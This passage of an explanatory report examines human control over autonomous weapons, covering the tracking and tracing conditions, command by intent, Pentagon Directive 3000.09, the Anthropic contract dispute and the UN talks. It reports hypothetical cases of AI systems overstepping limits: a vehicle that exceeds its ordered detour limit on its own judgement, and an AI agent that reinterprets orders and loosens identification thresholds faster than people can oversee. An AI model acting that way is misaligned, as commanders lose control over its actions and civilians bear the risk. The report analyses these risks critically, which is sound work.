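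The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more precise basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will on which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that is their own. Their account has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If commanders want to destroy radars but spare hospitals, the weapon's behaviour must change when a hospital is nearby.
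- *Tracing*: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its abilities and likely effects, and who understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A landmine can satisfy tracing, because the person who lays it may know what it does, but it fails tracking because it reacts to a child's weight as readily as a soldier's. Software that spares hospitals for reasons nobody understands might satisfy tracking but would fail tracing. An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds may satisfy neither condition, even though the officer is formally in the loop.

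On this account, people can keep control from a distance, and pressing the button doesn't guarantee that they have it. But the account doesn't settle whose reasons count when commanders, lawyers and politicians disagree, and it sets no threshold for how closely a system must track those reasons. Armies would have to turn the two conditions into tests, such as placing protected objects next to targets and asking operators to predict what the weapon will do.

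DiNapoli thinks people can compensate for less control at one stage with more at another. He compares this to a father walking in a park with his own child and a neighbour's. The father trusts his own child to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching her, but he stays ready to grab the other one. Extensive testing may likewise justify less supervision of a weapon, but only in situations that the tests cover. Testing cannot reveal that a village will move its market to a different street on a particular morning, so somebody has to supply that information later.

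### Commanding machines by intent

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with *meaningful human command*. They base it on mission command, an approach with roots in the Prussian army. In this approach, commanders explain the purpose, limits and desired result, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The term *meaningful human command* comes from Kate Devitt, who proposed in 2023 that commanders write directives for autonomous weapons in advance, much as patients do for future medical care.

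The best argument from those who favor less supervision is that an enemy can defeat a machine that needs constant supervision by jamming its radio link. A machine that can interpret its orders can continue without the link, as a cut-off platoon would.

They illustrate this with a fictional self-driving vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the best way round adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the purpose of the order is to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

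A sergeant who did the same would deserve praise. But if the machine were a weapon, it would have exceeded a limit because it judged that its mission required it to. Similarly, a drone ordered to stay within four square kilometres might follow a tank into a village outside that area. On Deveraux's reading of Pentagon policy, an American weapon that needs to change its mission but can't reach an operator must return to base or destroy itself. That rule is safer for attacks, even though it means losing some missions.

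A machine that interprets its orders also takes over part of the decision. Davidovic (2026) describes an AI agent ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent divides the order into smaller goals and rearranges them as new aircraft appear. If its records show that shade from trees previously changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it may also accept a less certain identification. Each step can be sensible, but together they can produce an attack that neither the commander nor the developer intended.

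These agents may improve tracking while making tracing harder. Davidovic gives the example of a commander who says that one of several trucks may contain a hostage. An agent could search all the camera images for the hostage's blue clothes, although nobody had programmed that goal. Older software would probably not have adjusted to the commander's new reason for caution. But if the agent selects the wrong truck, investigators may struggle to find a person who could have foreseen how it would act on the request.

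Davidovic's minimum requirement is that human judgement help explain why an attack happened. A person's approval of the final attack doesn't meet this requirement if an AI agent selected the evidence. She compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the missing video explains the mistake. In her view, supervising the agent in real time doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent works too fast for people to follow without another AI.

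She worries about the machine's ability to interpret what the commander wants, but meaningful human command depends on that ability. Her suggestion to keep some parts of the software outside the language model's interpretation would partly solve this problem. An army could use those parts to enforce the limits on area, time and target type. The agent could then propose a detour or a new way to search, but it could not attack outside those limits, however it interpreted its orders.

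### Three cases

The table applies the four placements to a ship under attack by eight fast missiles, a drone whose radio link fails near its target, and a planned strike on a building.

| Placement | Ship's missile defence | Drone under jamming | Planned strike on a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Preserves a check on each object; gives up most of the interceptors that could be fired in time | Preserves the choice of target if a person marks it before the link fails; gives up the chance to respond to later changes | Preserves judgement about this building and its surroundings; gives up some staff time |
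| Veto | Preserves speed and a way to stop repeated errors; gives up control over the first shots | Preserves nothing once the link fails, but works until impact with a fibre-optic cable | Preserves a way to react if civilians arrive; gives up cheaper weapons without a live picture or a way to abort |
| Command before launch | Preserves the captain's knowledge of local traffic; gives up the check on each object | Preserves the ability to attack without any link; gives up the choice of the particular target | Saves time if it covers a whole class of buildings; gives up judgement about this one |
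| Design and testing | Preserves a fast, consistent response; gives up knowledge of today's traffic | Preserves automatic reasons to abort; gives up responses to events nobody foresaw | Preserves accurate weapons and automatic checks on data; gives up judgement about the building's current value |

For the ship, command in advance is the best main safeguard, because the crew could approve only two of the eight interceptors in time. The captain can limit automatic fire to times when an attack is likely, exclude known airliner routes and keep an operator ready to stop the system. Good testing matters too, because the first shots will leave before the operator can judge them. The case for approving each shot is much stronger when the missiles are slower.

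The drone's operator should choose the particular target whenever the link lasts long enough. The software that steers the final approach can then turn the drone away if it loses track of the target or detects a protected object nearby.

If jamming is so strong that nobody can mark a target, the army has to choose between not attacking and letting the drone search for one. A search is easiest to justify when the target is a distinctive military object and the search covers a small area that civilians have left and lasts only a short time. It is hardest to justify in a city.

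Time is rarely short in a planned strike, so there is little reason to give up individual approval. A veto is also useful if the weapon allows one, because people may enter the target building after the strike is approved. Advance permission to strike any building that fits a description would save work, but people would then be judging a type of building instead of the specific target.

The approval also depends on decisions that software made earlier. At an American exercise in 2020, one system combined sensor data, another generated target coordinates and a third matched targets with weapons. DiNapoli notes that none of these systems was legally a weapon, so the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons did not cover them. He wants meaningful human control to apply to this software too. When the target is a building, that means designing the software to show the age and source of its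 information, and having somebody check both before the officer approves the strike.

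## What do governments now require of the human?

Governments have written few rules about where in an attack a person must decide. The United States, which has some of the most detailed public rules, requires officials to test and approve many autonomous weapons in advance but doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. At the United Nations, governments agreed in November 2026 to spend two years drafting international rules, but didn't decide whether those rules will be legally binding.

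### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the American standard. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

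The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A pilot who picks out one vehicle can meet the standard, and so can a captain who switches Phalanx to automatic mode and lets it select among incoming missiles. This flexibility is useful because a rule strict enough for a planned strike would stop a ship from using its last defence. But it also makes the standard hard to violate, since an officer can nearly always argue that the level of judgement suited the situation.

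Most of the concrete duties apply before an attack. The armed services must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to jam or deceive it. Lawyers must review it, and the services must certify that its operators have the necessary training. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. During an attack, the weapon must stay within the area and time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get input from an operator. Deveraux also recommends limits of this kind, but the directive gives no figures for them.

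Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the intended operating environment requires new reviews. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the reviews, but not the standard of human judgement.

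Whether a weapon needs the reviews depends largely on who selects its targets. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. The table applies the directive to weapons and software from earlier examples.

| Weapon or software | How the directive treats it | Senior reviews |
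|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous, even if the radio link then fails | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same drone with a live picture and a stop button | Autonomous, because it can attack without further input | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed ship | Autonomous, but exempt as supervised defence against objects | No |
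| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |
| Program that attacks computer networks by itself | Outside the directive | No |
| Software that ranks targets for a commander | Outside the directive if it is not part of a weapon system | No |

A Patriot battery set to auto-fire mode to protect a base would probably qualify for the same exemption as Phalanx, although a battery in that mode killed Nathan White in 2003. The exemption removes only the senior reviews, so the army must still test the system and train its crews.

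### How closely the Pentagon follows its own rules

Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore doesn't know how many weapons officials have approved or rejected, and can't tell how strict the senior reviews are.

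KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports findings that Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office released on 14 October 2026. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo. Officials understand the tenets to be important, but the tenets have less force than a formal instruction. Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them, but four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

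Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't show that anyone violated the directive. The answers about monitoring are still a concern, because the directive relies on monitoring to reveal when a weapon or its surroundings have changed so much that the old tests no longer apply. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The auditors recommended fixing the shortage, though they also reported that the Pentagon is unlikely to add staff.

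### A targeting doctrine in which AI may act first

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report. The doctrine says that in current practice a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

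This would move people from in the loop to on the loop, and in some cases out of it. But the chapter is a forecast, and it doesn't authorise commanders to use such systems now. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for obeying the law of war, whatever software they use. The document calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not provide them.

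A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the official did not explain which decisions are critical. Phalanx in automatic mode does select and strike targets, so the second claim is true only if "AI" excludes older automated weapons. The statement is also not binding, and the directive permits more than the official described.

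### The update that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. Three months after that deadline, there was still no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text is the latest known version, but it may no longer be in force.

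The memorandum gives some idea of what the president wants. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers" to its deployment. It also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet this definition. Its accountability provisions hold commanders responsible mainly for obligations such as respecting free speech and the privacy of American citizens, so they add little protection for civilians in a country under attack.

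NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the order made a relatively obscure policy document the focus of an argument in Washington. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to study the risks. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily introduced weapons into causing an accident, so that a host country would restrict American forces' use of its bases or airspace.

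Analysts disagree about how much the definitions should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This could close the gap that DiNapoli identified, because officials would have to review the programs that find and rank targets as well as the missile. But those programs may change every few weeks, and it would be hard to keep up with them using a review designed for missiles. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

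### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's rules also affect the companies that supply its AI. In January 2026, it adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, whose models ran on classified military networks, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company, including labelling it a supply-chain risk.

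Anthropic gave two reasons for its position on weapons, according to NDTV. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company held that people should make the final decision to use force. These reasons could lead to different policies later, because better models would weaken the first, but someone who accepts the second could still object to a model that never made a mistake.

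In the June memorandum, the clearest statement of the government's side of the argument, the White House seeks to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend. Soldiers could die if a supplier withdrew its software during a battle. Another argument is that voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions about weapons but can't remove a company's managers.

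I think each side has a good point about a different question. A developer usually knows more than its customer about how its model fails, so it should warn the customer, as American law already encourages military contractors to do. But a warning leaves the decision to the government, while a contractual ban takes away part of it. A company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous, but it is harder to justify letting the company shut the product off after soldiers have come to rely on it.

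The vocabulary made the dispute harder to follow. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous weapons", and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that an operator can stop. Tan sees the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap. "Any lawful use" also covers autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews, because American policy already permits them. A supplier that accepts the phrase gives up any say over whether its model is used in one.

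In a June memorandum, the government extended the Pentagon's position to other national-security agencies. The memorandum orders them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), a law firm's briefing, interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Later that month, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks.

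### What the Senate committee wants to put into law

Congress could give some of these rules more permanence. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a section on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. The committee largely supports the weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. It also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Arms Control Association explains that it would add several specific requirements:

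- People must be able to supervise the system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.
- AI must not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records would help most after an attack. If a strike hit an ambulance, investigators could see what the software had detected and why it had classified the vehicle as a target. They could also check the collection of incidents to see whether the same error had happened elsewhere.

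How much the supervision rule would change depends on whether it requires that people be able to supervise the weapon at all times. If it does, it could prohibit drones that finish an attack after losing their link. If it requires only a stop function that works while the link lasts, it would change much less. Enforcement is also a weak point, because the bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check these systems, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

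The draft has no legal force unless the House and the Senate agree on a final bill and the president signs it. Congress was apparently still working on the bill in mid-November, when Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on its progress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November and will take control in January. Jack Reed, who helped write the bill on which the committee based its text, is in line to chair the committee. If the provisions fail this year, he will be well placed to revive them.

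### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress debates these limits, the Pentagon is reorganising to use more drones. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

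Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this type. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives a more detailed account, in which the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may also require legislation. The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with more limited purchasing powers.

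The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, and it sets no new rule about who must decide on an attack. The command could still affect the quality of human oversight. The memo calls for dedicated careers in robotics, which might produce the expert operators that Hawley thought automated weapons need. The Senate version would also let the command run operational tests. An organisation under pressure to field weapons quickly would then help judge whether they are ready, so independent testers would become more important.

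### What governments agreed in Geneva

International talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. In September 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, a group of government experts was working on draft rules.

In the final stage of those negotiations, the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. One would have required a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. Others would have required weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably", or asked states to consider the ethics of using AI in combat.

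*Additional Protocol I* still requires attackers to verify targets, so removing the verification clause did not make unverified attacks legal. But the clause would have settled whether, in attacks with AI, a person must check each target or a commander can rely on a well-tested weapon and a limited search area.

The treaty's members then met for a five-day Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

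As a compromise, the experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" and will recommend its legal status, which could be a binding protocol to the treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome weakened. The mandate commits governments to work on a text rather than hold another round of general discussion, but the countries that opposed a treaty can still block one in 2028.

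### Why governments disagree

The United States has long argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Its recent documents add a concern about competition. The June memorandum accuses rivals of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, and the targeting doctrine suggests that their progress may force American forces to use fully autonomous systems. A binding requirement to verify each target could rule out such systems even if American commanders considered them necessary.

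Russia wants each state to define human control for itself, and it also considers existing law sufficient. That would let it keep using drones like the ones that hit Zaporizhzhia without breaking any new rule. This argument has some force because the duties in existing law apply to every weapon, but it does not settle the disagreement about verifying targets.

Supporters of binding rules worry that the weapons are spreading faster than diplomats can respond, and Brazil's ambassador made a similar complaint in Geneva. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Its proposal would still allow systems such as Phalanx, which shoot at objects.

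The ICRC also points out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations on an instrument. Only roughly 100 wanted binding rules soon, but a state can support negotiations without committing itself to a binding result or an early deadline. The General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions can't force states to sign a treaty. Supporters could negotiate one outside the Geneva process, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, though it might still put political pressure on them.

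China has kept the narrow definition it gave in 2018. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks would ban only weapons that meet all five of its criteria, and would allow those that people can suspend at any time. An army could therefore avoid the ban by adding a stop function.

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American standard, this allows different amounts of human involvement for different weapons. Britain has also preferred guidance based on existing law to a new treaty. Ukraine reportedly restricts autonomous targeting but has been testing it. It has a stronger reason than most countries to keep this option, because it is fighting a larger army under heavy jamming.

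### Before, during and after an attack

The table compares what the main rules and proposals would require of people. The Senate text has the most specific requirements for the period after an attack, but it is only a draft.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Before an attack | During an attack | After an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Additional Protocol I* | Binding on its parties; the US accepts its core rules as customary law | Planners and commanders do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm | They cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military | Commanders report and punish violations |
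| Directive 3000.09 | Latest public version dates from 2023; update overdue or unannounced | Officials test and review the weapon; the services train operators; many autonomous weapons need senior approval | Operators follow the law of war; nobody has to approve each attack | The services monitor the system and retest it after changes |
| US targeting doctrine | Revised in April 2026; unpublished | Commanders set priorities, effects and timing | A person initiates actions now, but may only monitor them in future | Commanders remain responsible |
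| Senate committee text | Draft | Officials test and review the system | People can supervise, intervene and take manual control | Investigators can use targeting records; the Pentagon collects incident reports |
| ICRC proposal | Proposal | States rule out unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Users of other autonomous weapons obey further restrictions | No specific duty in its November statement |
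| UN instrument | Two-year mandate to draft it; legal force undecided | Nothing yet | Nothing yet; negotiators reportedly dropped human verification of targets from the September draft | Nothing yet |
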